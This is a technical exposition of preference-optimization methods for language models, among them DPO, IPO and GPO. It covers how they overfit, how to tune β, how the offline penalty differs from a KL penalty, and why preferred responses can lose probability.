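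A small sample of preference labels is often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent labels will all favor y 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that when each prompt has only one labelled pair, as in some public datasets, the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference at any strength of regularisation. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a similar result for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own adjustable parameter. In that setting, β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot make training approach a different one.

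Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this failure, even though it fits its reward model to the same labels, because the reward model is underfitted in practice. A perfect fit would require infinite rewards, but regularisation keeps them finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard.

This explanation is plausible, but it describes practice and is not a theorem. It also suggests that a developer could avoid the problem by stopping DPO training early, as the paper mentions. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO policies reflect the reference in practice, and attribute this to implicit limits on training such as this one. They add that once training cannot reach every policy, the best reachable policy for the DPO loss may not be the best reachable one for the RLHF objective. In a small simulation, they added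 the same weight penalty to both objectives. The two solutions coincided when the penalty was zero and moved well apart as it grew. Early stopping may therefore solve the problem, but a developer who relies on it can no longer justify DPO by its equivalence to RLHF.

Fisch and colleagues tested whether bringing back an explicit reward model helps. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts on sets of 30,000 comparisons, and varied the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Policies trained to reproduce a reward model's score differences did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better on biased data. This supports using explicit reward models, though the experiment deals more with a bias towards length than with the infinite rewards in Azar and colleagues' argument.

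### Deriving IPO

If an unbounded Ψ causes the problem, a bounded one should cure it. Azar and colleagues choose the simplest, the identity Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The objective becomes

p*(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where p*(π ≻ μ) is the chance that a response from π beats a response from μ. The reward in disguise is p*(y ≻ μ), the average win rate of y against μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

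One could estimate these win rates and run reinforcement learning on them. To avoid that, Azar and colleagues turn the formula for the best policy into a set of equations. Dividing the formula for y by the formula for y′ removes the rescaling constant, and taking logarithms gives

h_π(y, y′) = [p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ, with h_π(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

The left side is the log-ratio gap for an arbitrary pair of responses, not yet labeled as preferred and rejected. The right side is at most 1/τ, so the best policy multiplies the reference odds between two responses by at most e (about 2.7) at τ = 1 and by at most about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

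The best policy solves this equation for every pair at once. To find it, square the difference between the two sides and average over pairs from μ:

L(π) = E_{y,y′∼μ}[(h_π(y, y′) − [p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ)²].

The loss is zero at π*. By Theorem 2, π* is its only minimum, local or global, if μ and π_ref cover the same responses. When the policy is written as a softmax, each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, its logit. The loss is a quadratic function of the logits and is flat only when they all change by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. If μ misses some responses, there can be infinitely many minima.

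The loss still contains win rates that nobody knows. A dataset supplies only a label I(y, y′), which is 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues replace the whole difference of win rates with this label:

E_{y,y′∼μ}[(h_π(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ)²].

At first sight this looks wrong. The average label for a pair is p*(y ≻ y′), which is not the difference between two win rates. Proposition 3 shows that the two losses nonetheless differ only by a constant. Expanding the squares, the h_π² terms are identical and the terms without h_π do not involve the policy, so only the cross-terms need checking. Let a(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and w(y) = p*(y ≻ μ). Then h_π = a(y) − a(y′), and the cross-term with the label is

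E[h_π I] = E[a(y) w(y)] − E[a(y′)(1 − w(y′))] = E[(2w(y) − 1) a(y)].

With the win rates it is

E[h_π (w(y) − w(y′))] = 2E[a(y) w(y)] − 2E[a(y)] E[w(y)],

and because the average win rate of μ against itself is one half, this is the same number. The errors for individual pairs cancel over the whole distribution.

The cancellation requires both responses to be sampled independently from the same μ. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer violates this condition. A developer can still minimise the loss on such data, but the resulting policy may not be the one derived in theory.

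One step remains. Each labelled pair can enter the loss in two orders, as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Using both reduces the noise in the estimate. With ρ for the gap between winner and loser, the average of the two terms is

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

So the target gap of 1/(2τ) is the midpoint between the targets for the two orders.

IPO's target is the same for every pair, however much better the winner is. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case of their reward-matching loss in which every winner has reward 1 and every loser 0. The strength of a preference affects the average target only when labels on the same pair disagree. If a share q of them favors y, the average target for h_π(y, y′) falls to (2q − 1)/(2τ). With a single label, IPO moves the pair to the full 1/(2τ) even if 20% of people would have chosen the other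 response. IPO also overfits such labels, but τ limits how much.

That control applies only to the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, the loss does not stop the individual probabilities from moving away from their reference values.

### The case of two responses

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses, a uniform reference, a uniform μ and judges who always prefer y₁. Half of y₁'s opponents are copies of itself, against which it wins half the time, so its win rate is 3/4, and that of y₂ is 1/4. The best IPO policy is

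π*(y₁) = exp(0.75/τ)/[exp(0.75/τ) + exp(0.25/τ)] = σ(0.5/τ).

The probability of y₁ under IPO's best policy is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the reference value of 0.5 as τ grows. Under DPO it is 1 at every τ. The same formulas apply when judges disagree, and the table shows the probability of y₁ under each method's best policy.

| Share preferring y₁ | Method | τ = 10 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
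|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | IPO | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 80% | DPO | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 99% | IPO | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 99% | DPO | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100% | IPO | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 100% | DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At τ = 10, raising the share of judges who prefer y₁ from 99% to 100% moves DPO's probability of y₁ from 0.61 to 1 and barely changes IPO's. Azar and colleagues wanted this insensitivity, but it can be a drawback if the remaining 1% are cases where y₁ does serious harm, because a developer may then care about the difference between 99% and 99.99%.

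The same τ also regularises DPO and IPO by different amounts. Near a preference probability of 1/2, the log-odds rise four times as fast as the probability, so DPO moves further from the reference policy than IPO does, even in well-behaved cases. A larger τ for DPO would remove most of that difference, but it would not help in the bottom row.

### The bandit experiments

The paper's experiments are bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions without a prompt. Three actions, y_a, y_b and y_c, stand in for responses, and the policy is a softmax of three numbers. Azar and colleagues trained it on each loss for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds, and the results hardly varied.

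In their first dataset, which has one comparison for each pair, y_a beats both y_b and y_c, and y_b beats y_c. DPO put all the probability on y_a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when τ was large. IPO's formula gives 45%, 32% and 23% for the three actions at τ = 1, and 96% for y_a at τ = 0.1. With one label per pair, the only other possible outcome is a cycle, which they set aside. By symmetry, both losses would leave the policy uniform on a cycle, so the contrast between them depends on having an unbeaten action.

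In a related experiment with an action y_c that never wins, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every τ, whereas under IPO the decline depends on τ. They consider this the more common danger, since in a large space of responses most appear rarely and many never win. However, the dataset printed in the paper cannot be the one they used, because it contains only two opposite judgements between y_a and y_b, and on those data neither loss has any gradient for y_c. The claim does hold for an action that appears in the data only as a loser.

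The four-action experiment uses known preferences that no rewards can fit. Action y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time. Among the other three, y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 75% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that IPO picked y₄ and DPO picked y₁ at τ = 0.1. They attribute this difference to the lopsided 99% preference for y₁ over y₂.

That explanation does not hold for the exact DPO optimum. Let r be DPO's implicit reward. If pairs come independently from μ, setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives, for every action y,

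E_{y′∼μ}[σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = p*(y ≻ μ).

The left side increases with r(y), so DPO ranks the actions by their win rates against μ, as IPO does. With a uniform μ, the win rate of y₄ is 0.69 and that of y₁ is 0.50. In the solution, the implicit reward of y₄ is about 0.85 higher than that of y₁, which at τ = 0.1 gives y₄ almost all the probability. If a DPO run ended on y₁, the cause must be the sampled data, the choice of pairs or the training. On data like these, the two methods agree on which action is best, though they can differ greatly in how far they move from the reference.

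An appendix scales the test up to 1,000 actions. Judges are indifferent between all of them and the reference is uniform, so the policy should not change. The dataset has 1,000 random comparisons, so each action appears twice on average, and more than a third never win. At small τ both methods failed, and DPO pushed the probability of some losing actions down to about e^(−57). As τ rose, IPO returned to a nearly uniform policy, but DPO did not. With 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as data accumulated, and IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons as DPO. In both tests the reference is already the best policy, so any method that stays closer to it will look better.

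Azar and colleagues conclude that their minimal experiments are enough to prove that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, and they leave language models to future work. The experiments confirm the overfitting argument in its original setting, a bandit problem where each action has its own parameter and training runs to convergence. In a language model, all responses share billions of parameters, so changing one probability changes many others, and developers usually stop after one or two passes over the data. The experiments therefore don't show how often a real DPO run gets close to the degenerate solution. Tang and colleagues remark that real preferences are almost never deterministic, in which case DPO should behave reasonably. But when a dataset has only one label per pair, the observed preference is deterministic even if judges would disagree.

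IPO can also produce a greedy policy. In a similar three-action test, Hu and colleagues used Bradley–Terry preferences and a regularisation strength of only 0.00001, and both DPO and IPO learned policies that put all their probability on the best action.

### Why Ψ and f are different generalisations

ΨPO and GPO both contain DPO and IPO, but Ψ changes the goal of training, while GPO's f changes how training fits the labels.

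A developer can apply any f directly to a dataset, but most choices of Ψ do not give a usable loss this way, because the objective needs probabilities and the dataset contains labels. Suppose a share q of judges prefers y. Applying Ψ to each label and averaging gives qΨ(1) + (1 − q)Ψ(0), which is a straight line in q. This equals Ψ(q) for every q only if Ψ is also a straight line, as the identity is. For the log-odds, Ψ(1) and Ψ(0) are infinite. Azar and colleagues therefore derive a sampled loss only for the identity, and Hu and colleagues confirm that the step depends on IPO's particular reward and will not generally work for others. DPO's loss is derived differently and corresponds to the log-odds objective only if Bradley–Terry holds.

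The families overlap at IPO. Tang and colleagues note that a reward model trained with the squared loss learns p*(y ≻ μ), up to constants, without any assumption about the preferences. In GPO's notation it learns twice the win rate, so GPO's β equals 2τ. Writing that reward in terms of its optimal policy and substituting it into the squared loss gives a second derivation of IPO, similar to DPO's.

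IPO drops Bradley–Terry but still reduces each response to one number and ranks every response, even when the preferences are circular. The gain is that this number has a meaning whether or not rewards exist, although that meaning depends on μ.

### How the optimum depends on who wrote the comparison responses

A response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, found that, as a result, the choice of μ can change which response ranks highest under IPO.

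Their Proposition 4 shows that no fixed μ guarantees that IPO will rank a Condorcet winner first. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other in head-to-head comparison. In their counterexample, μ is uniform over three responses. Response 1 beats each of the others 58% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 92% of the time. Response 2 has a higher win rate than response 1, 0.61 versus 0.56, because it beats response 3 so often. IPO therefore ranks response 2 first, although most people prefer response 1 to it. DPO ranks by the same win rates, so it also ranks response 2 first.

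If 80% of the samples are response 1 and the others make up 10% each, the order reverses, with win rates of 0.52 and about 0.48. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable μ always exists when there is a Condorcet winner. Their construction samples the winner nearly all the time, so its win rate is close to one half and every other response's is lower. This is of little practical use because it requires knowing the winner beforehand, and they leave the estimation problem open. They argue that good models produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler would, which moves μ closer to a suitable one.

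Even when preferences are transitive, with each response preferred to all those below it, changing μ can move the best response to any position except last. Changing μ cannot alter the ranking under strong transitivity, which requires that, for any three ranked responses, the preference for the first over the third is at least as strong as the preferences for the first over the second and the second over the third. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition.

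Even under Bradley–Terry, μ affects how far IPO moves the policy. Take three responses with rewards 1, 0 and −3. With a uniform μ, the win rates of the best two differ by 0.16, and at τ = 0.1 IPO multiplies the odds between them by about 5. If μ samples each of the top two 45% of the time, the difference is 0.21 and the factor is about 8. The difference grows because both good responses nearly always beat the poor one, so comparisons with it hardly separate them. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that shifting μ towards better responses widens the gaps, under a condition on how the preferences are spread. DPO does not depend on μ in this way when Bradley–Terry holds, because it recovers the same reward differences from any μ that covers all the responses.

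A developer might let μ follow the policy, so that the comparison responses no longer depend on how the data happened to be collected. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that if both responses come from the current policy, the solution of IPO becomes a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the judges' preference, each with a KL penalty. At this equilibrium, no other policy does better against the solution than the solution itself, once the penalties are counted.

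Repeated rounds of IPO may not reach the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues analyse rounds in which each new policy is the exact IPO optimum for data from the last one. With three responses in a cycle, each beating the next 75% of the time, a fixed uniform reference and data entirely from the current policy, the policies oscillate around the equilibrium whenever τ is below about 0.14. If preferences are strictly ordered and strongly transitive, and each round's policy also becomes the next round's reference, all the probability ends up on the top response.

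Chen and colleagues checked both patterns on preferences built from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, using 118 circular and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of four responses. Larger updates and closer tracking of the current policy increased the oscillation in the circular sets and the concentration in the transitive sets. The simulation applies the IPO formula to four probabilities and trains no language model. Some of the cycles result from the simulation's design, because Chen and colleagues compared each pair on a randomly chosen attribute, such as helpfulness for one pair and verbosity for another.

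## How the loss function and β hold the policy near the reference

The RLHF objective keeps the policy near the reference by subtracting β times the KL divergence. The offline loss E[f(βρ)] has no such penalty, so any pull toward the reference must come from the shape of f and the size of β. Tang and colleagues study this pull by expanding the loss around the point where training starts.

### Near the start of training

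At the start ρ is zero for every pair. Close to zero, a parabola with the same value, slope and curvature approximates f well, which gives

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0)β² E[ρ²].

Because f′(0) is negative, the linear term falls as ρ grows, so minimising it makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The quadratic term is smallest when ρ is zero for every pair, and it penalises a gap in either direction. Completing the square turns the two terms, up to a constant, into

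½ f″(0)β² E[(ρ − 1/(κβ))²], where κ = |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

This is IPO's loss with a target gap of 1/(κβ). Every smooth loss with positive curvature at zero therefore begins training like IPO, with κβ in place of β. The curvature penalises movement and the slope rewards it, so κ, the curvature divided by the size of the slope, measures the relative strength of the regularisation. For the squared loss, κ is 1. The logistic function has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero, so its κ is 1/2. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts out like the squared loss at β = 0.05, with a target gap of 20 instead of the 10 that the squared loss has at β = 0.1. The hinge function is linear around zero, so its κ is 0 and it does not penalise movement at first.

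How well the parabola approximates the logistic loss depends on z = βρ. At z = 1 the parabola gives 0.318, and the true loss is 0.313. At z = 2 the parabola reaches its minimum, so minimizing it would no longer widen the gap, but the logistic loss still has 24% of its slope at z = 0.

### Far from the start

The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap at larger z, as a share of its strength at z = 0. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

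| Function | κ | z = 0.5 | z = 1.5 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1/2 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Savage | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep widening the gap, but their gradients shrink as it grows. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop widening it at z = 1, and the squared loss pulls the gap back to its target if it overshoots. Tang and colleagues ran IPO's three-action bandit problem with all six losses at β = 1. The first three drove the policy to a single action, while the other three kept it closer to the uniform reference.

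A fading gradient still restrains the policy, because it slows it down. Suppose that gradient descent could adjust the gap of one pair directly, in very small steps. Under the exponential loss the gap would grow at the rate βe^(−βρ), so after training time t it would be

ρ = log(1 + β²t)/β.

Once training is well under way, a hundredfold increase in t adds about 4.6/β to the gap, which is 46 at β = 0.1 and 0.46 at β = 10. The gap grows without bound at any β, but at a large β it stays small for any realistic amount of training. Under the squared loss, the gap would be (1 − e^(−2β²t))/β, which approaches 1/β.

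### What this implies for choosing β

Tang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a larger β than the squared or hinge loss to stay equally close to the reference. How much larger than the squared loss's β depends on how far the judges agree, because DPO's logistic loss is minimized at the log-odds of the preference and the squared loss at 2q − 1. To get the same gap from both, the factor of 2 suggested by the ratio κ is about right only when the judges are almost evenly split. The factor rises to 2.2 at 75% agreement and 4.7 at 99%, and no factor is large enough when the judges are unanimous.

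So κ is a good guide for pairs whose labels are almost evenly split, and the tail of the loss function matters most for pairs whose labels all agree. When each pair has only one label, every pair looks unanimous. The network reduces this effect somewhat because it gives similar pairs similar outputs, so their conflicting labels partly cancel.

A single β also applies the same restraint to every prompt, including those on which the reference policy needs no correction. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that no loss of this kind can improve the policy where the reference is poor and also preserve it where the reference is already ideal, meaning that its probabilities match human preferences. If 75% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, an ideal policy generates y₁ three times as often as y₂. Starting from such a reference, DPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds by another 3, so the trained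 policy generates y₁ 90% of the time. This change suits a developer who wants the most popular answer every time, but not one who wants varied answers.

### Why the penalty on dataset responses is not the KL penalty

Let a(y) again be log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)]. The quadratic term penalises ρ² = [a(y_w) − a(y_l)]², averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If both responses come independently from μ, then E[½ρ²] is the variance of a(y) under μ. The KL divergence is the mean of a(y) under the policy itself. Both are zero when the policy equals the reference, but they can differ greatly otherwise.

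Their gradients show the connection. Differentiating the KL divergence gives

∇KL = E_{y∼π_θ}[a(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E_{y∼π_θ}[∇log π_θ(y)],

and the second expectation is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Now draw two responses independently from the current policy and differentiate ½ρ², treating the samples as fixed. The result is

[a(y₁) − a(y₂)] · [∇log π_θ(y₁) − ∇log π_θ(y₂)].

In the expanded gradient, the terms that mix y₁ with y₂ average to zero, leaving 2E[a(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], which is twice the KL gradient. Tang and colleagues give the two gradients as equal because they drop the factor of 2 in their algebra, which changes only the scale. *VarGrad* (2020) had already proved a very similar result for the variance of a log-ratio.

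The squared penalty thus reproduces the KL gradient if the samples come from the model being trained. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this also holds for single responses, where differentiating ½a(y)² on the model's own samples gives exactly the KL gradient. Differentiating a(y) itself gives zero on average, and so no regularisation, even though the average of a(y) is the KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the squared version also becomes biased when the samples come from another policy. Offline training always uses such samples.

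When the penalty is computed on dataset samples, it weights each response by how often it occurs in the data, not by how often the policy now generates it. Suppose the dataset contains only y₁ and y₂, and the reference gives them 49% each and a third response 2%. If training moves the policy to 10%, 10% and 80%, the log-ratios of y₁ and y₂ fall equally, so the gap between them is zero. The offline penalty is therefore also zero, even though the KL divergence from the reference is 2.6 nats.

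*The Importance of Online Data* proves a formal version of this weakness. If the reference gives some response zero probability, a policy can fit the data as well as DPO or IPO requires and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference. IPO's fixed target does not prevent this because it constrains only the gaps between responses in the dataset. In RLHF, by contrast, a reward model with outputs between −R and R limits the optimal policy's KL divergence to 2R/β. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence can be large but not infinite.

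The same paper tests a remedy called HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the model. Unlike DPO, HyPO therefore has to generate text during training. On Reddit summaries, it cut the KL divergence of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised its win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. At 2.8 billion parameters, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. DPO alone had evidently left the policy further from the reference than was useful.

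### The mixture-of-Gaussians counterexample

Tang and colleagues use a small example to show how the offline penalty differs from the KL divergence. The reference is a distribution over numbers with three narrow peaks, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy is the same distribution shifted by an adjustable amount c, and μ has three even narrower peaks in random places. The offline penalty and the KL divergence are both zero at c = 0, but the offline penalty also has local minima far from there, where gradient descent can get stuck.

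A simplified version shows why. Let μ have two equal peaks, at 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of 0.2 moves the policy's peaks off those of the reference, and the penalty E[½ρ²] is about 1. A shift of 0.8 puts a policy peak on both places where μ has samples, and the penalty drops to about 0.08. But the policy's third peak is at 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability, so the KL divergence is about 9.6. The penalty does not measure this difference because μ has no samples there.

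Training normally starts at the reference, the equivalent of c = 0, so such traps are less of a threat. Tang and colleagues checked this by recording the penalty and the KL divergence while they trained T5 models to summarize. As long as the penalty stayed small, the two rose together, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. A small change in the penalty therefore came with a change in KL about ten times as large. At small values of β, the penalty grew quickly and the two were less closely related. Offline training can therefore control the KL divergence only roughly, and it does so least well when the policy has already moved far from the reference.

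### The GPO summarization experiments

In early 2024, Tang and colleagues compared all six functions to see how much the choice of f matters in practice. They used a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had developed for RLHF. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to compare pairs of summaries and treated its labels as ground truth. They used this model to relabel the whole dataset and to score the trained policies, which had well under a billion parameters, against a fixed policy trained online with the same model. For each function they tried values of β from 0.01 to 100, trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and evaluated the policy every 2,000 steps.

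With every loss function, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The curves looked similar, peaking at about the same win rate and KL divergence. For DPO, β = 0.01 easily led to a large divergence and poor summaries, while β = 100 kept the policy too close to its starting point to improve much. The loss function hardly affected how good the best policy was, but it did affect which β produced that policy.

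The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. Tang and colleagues regard this as confirming their theory, and the direction of the difference is right. But the ratio κ cannot be the explanation. According to κ, the best β for DPO should be only twice that for the squared loss, and the exponential loss, with a κ of 1, should do best at the same β as the squared loss, yet it peaked near 10. The tail of the exponential loss explains this better, since it keeps widening gaps that the squared loss would narrow. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses also produced the smallest KL divergences, with the hinge loss in the middle.

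The figures of 1 and 10 are uncertain because they come from the 90th percentile of the win rates recorded during training, and the evaluation used only 256 prompts, all from the training set. Over the whole course of training, DPO seemed to do best at a β of about 1. In a second experiment, with human labels and Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge, almost every loss function did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and the win rates were again similar. The two experiments used different labels, judges and opponents, so it is unclear which change removed the tenfold difference.

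### Later evidence

These were small models on one task, but later work supports the main findings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell with all three losses. Under weak regularisation, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence grew. In such runs the number of training steps matters as much as β.

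At the same β, IPO ended at lower KL divergences than DPO and was less prone to this decline, as expected from the tail of its loss. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which was unexpected given its tail. Many pairs may never have reached the margin where the hinge loss becomes zero. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did at the same settings. The same β can therefore lead to different KL divergences, even with the same loss and dataset.

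The finding that tuned losses reach similar peak performance has also held up on newer models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, and none clearly beat DPO after tuning.

There is no known formula for the best β. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), developers have to find it by experiment, because it depends on the quality of the preference labels and the reference model and on how much change the developer wants. The amount of data should also matter. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers a policy that maximises a learned reward within a KL budget K. True reward at first grows roughly as √K, then declines beyond a point that must depend on how many comparisons were used to train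 the learned reward. If the same holds for offline losses, a β tuned on a small preference dataset may be wrong for a larger one.

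## Why both responses can lose probability

DPO often makes both good and bad responses less likely, although it is meant to make good ones more likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* shows that multiplying π_θ(y_w) and π_θ(y_l) by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

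In the earlier worked example, the better response has a log-probability of −30 under the policy and −32 under the reference, and the worse response has −18 and −17. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.554. If both policy log-probabilities fall by 5, the loss stays the same, although the better response is now about 150 times less likely. If the worse response then falls by another 3, the loss drops to 0.437, even though the better response, at −35, is about 20 times less likely than under the reference. SimPO's loss also stays the same when both responses' average log-probabilities per token fall equally.

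### When a training step lowers the better response

Whether the better response actually falls depends on the gradient. DPO's upward push on log π_θ(y_w) and its downward push on log π_θ(y_l) act on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

- |g_w|² − g_w·g_l for the better response,
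- g_w·g_l − |g_l|² for the worse one.

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by |g_w − g_l|², so the step always improves the loss. But the better response loses probability whenever g_w·g_l is larger than |g_w|². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the worse response's gradient to be longer. With |g_w| = 1, |g_l| = 3 and g_w·g_l = 1.5, the better response's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the worse one's by −7.5. Because f sets only the weight of the pair, replacing DPO's function with IPO's cannot make the better response gain probability on a single pair where it would otherwise lose it, though it can stop the change sooner.

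In a bandit problem where each response has its own logit, a step on one pair always raises the probability of the preferred response. The same step can lower that probability when responses share parameters. With many pairs, training can also lower the probability of a good response by pushing down a similar one elsewhere in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this semantic spillover.

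Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name "likelihood displacement" to a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They analysed it by treating the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent the text so far, as free parameters. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the two responses. Their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

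CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|².

This has the same form as the gradient condition above, with embeddings in place of gradients. It is an approximation because it sets certain coefficients to one, when most but not all of them are positive.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the response pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained models with DPO on each set separately. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher CHES scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because almost all embeddings have positive inner products and each extra token adds to H_w·H_l.

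### Where the lost probability goes

When a response loses probability, others must gain it. Suppose each response is a single token. The model gives token z a logit of W_z·h, where h is the hidden embedding and W_z is the token's vector. Training moves h in the direction of W_w − W_l, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's, so each token's logit changes in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l). The tokens with the largest dot product gain the most, and they need not resemble the preferred token.

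For example, let the first coordinate of W measure affirmation and the second how common a word is, with "Yes" at (1, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−2, −1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along (1, 2), which points towards affirmation because "Never" is more negative than "No". Moving h by (1, 2) raises the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 3, and lowers that of "Never" by 4. If the model started at 80% "No", 18% "Yes" and 2% "Never", it ends at 38% "No" and 62% "Yes". The loss still improves, because the probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never".

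Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 99% to 3%, but it moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign. IPO gave similar results, as did models without the fine-tuning stage. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or prior fine-tuning, but it can evidently occur without any of these.

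Longer responses add another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Once two responses diverge, training lowers the probability of rejected tokens in contexts where it raises no preferred token. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the third is rejected. A step of size one on the logits raises the first to 95.6% and lowers the second to 4.3%, although the second appears in neither response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions of high curvature, along which negative gradients make errors grow fast, and proposes an optimizer that favors flatter regions.

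### How large the falls are

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how log-probabilities changed in Pythia-410M after training on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The table gives these changes relative to the fine-tuned starting model.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
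| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected response on a schedule, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO shrinks the rejected response's log-ratio once its tokens have become unlikely. In one experiment, DPO made the preferred responses about 150,000 times less likely, while the model's most likely outputs gained 5.85 in log-probability. IPO made the preferred responses only 2.6 times less likely, probably because its loss stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. The DPO figures may be unusually large because the model was small and trained for five or six epochs.

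The fall in probability often comes late in training. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred responses first rose under DPO, then dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps. Stopping training early should therefore avoid part of the drop.

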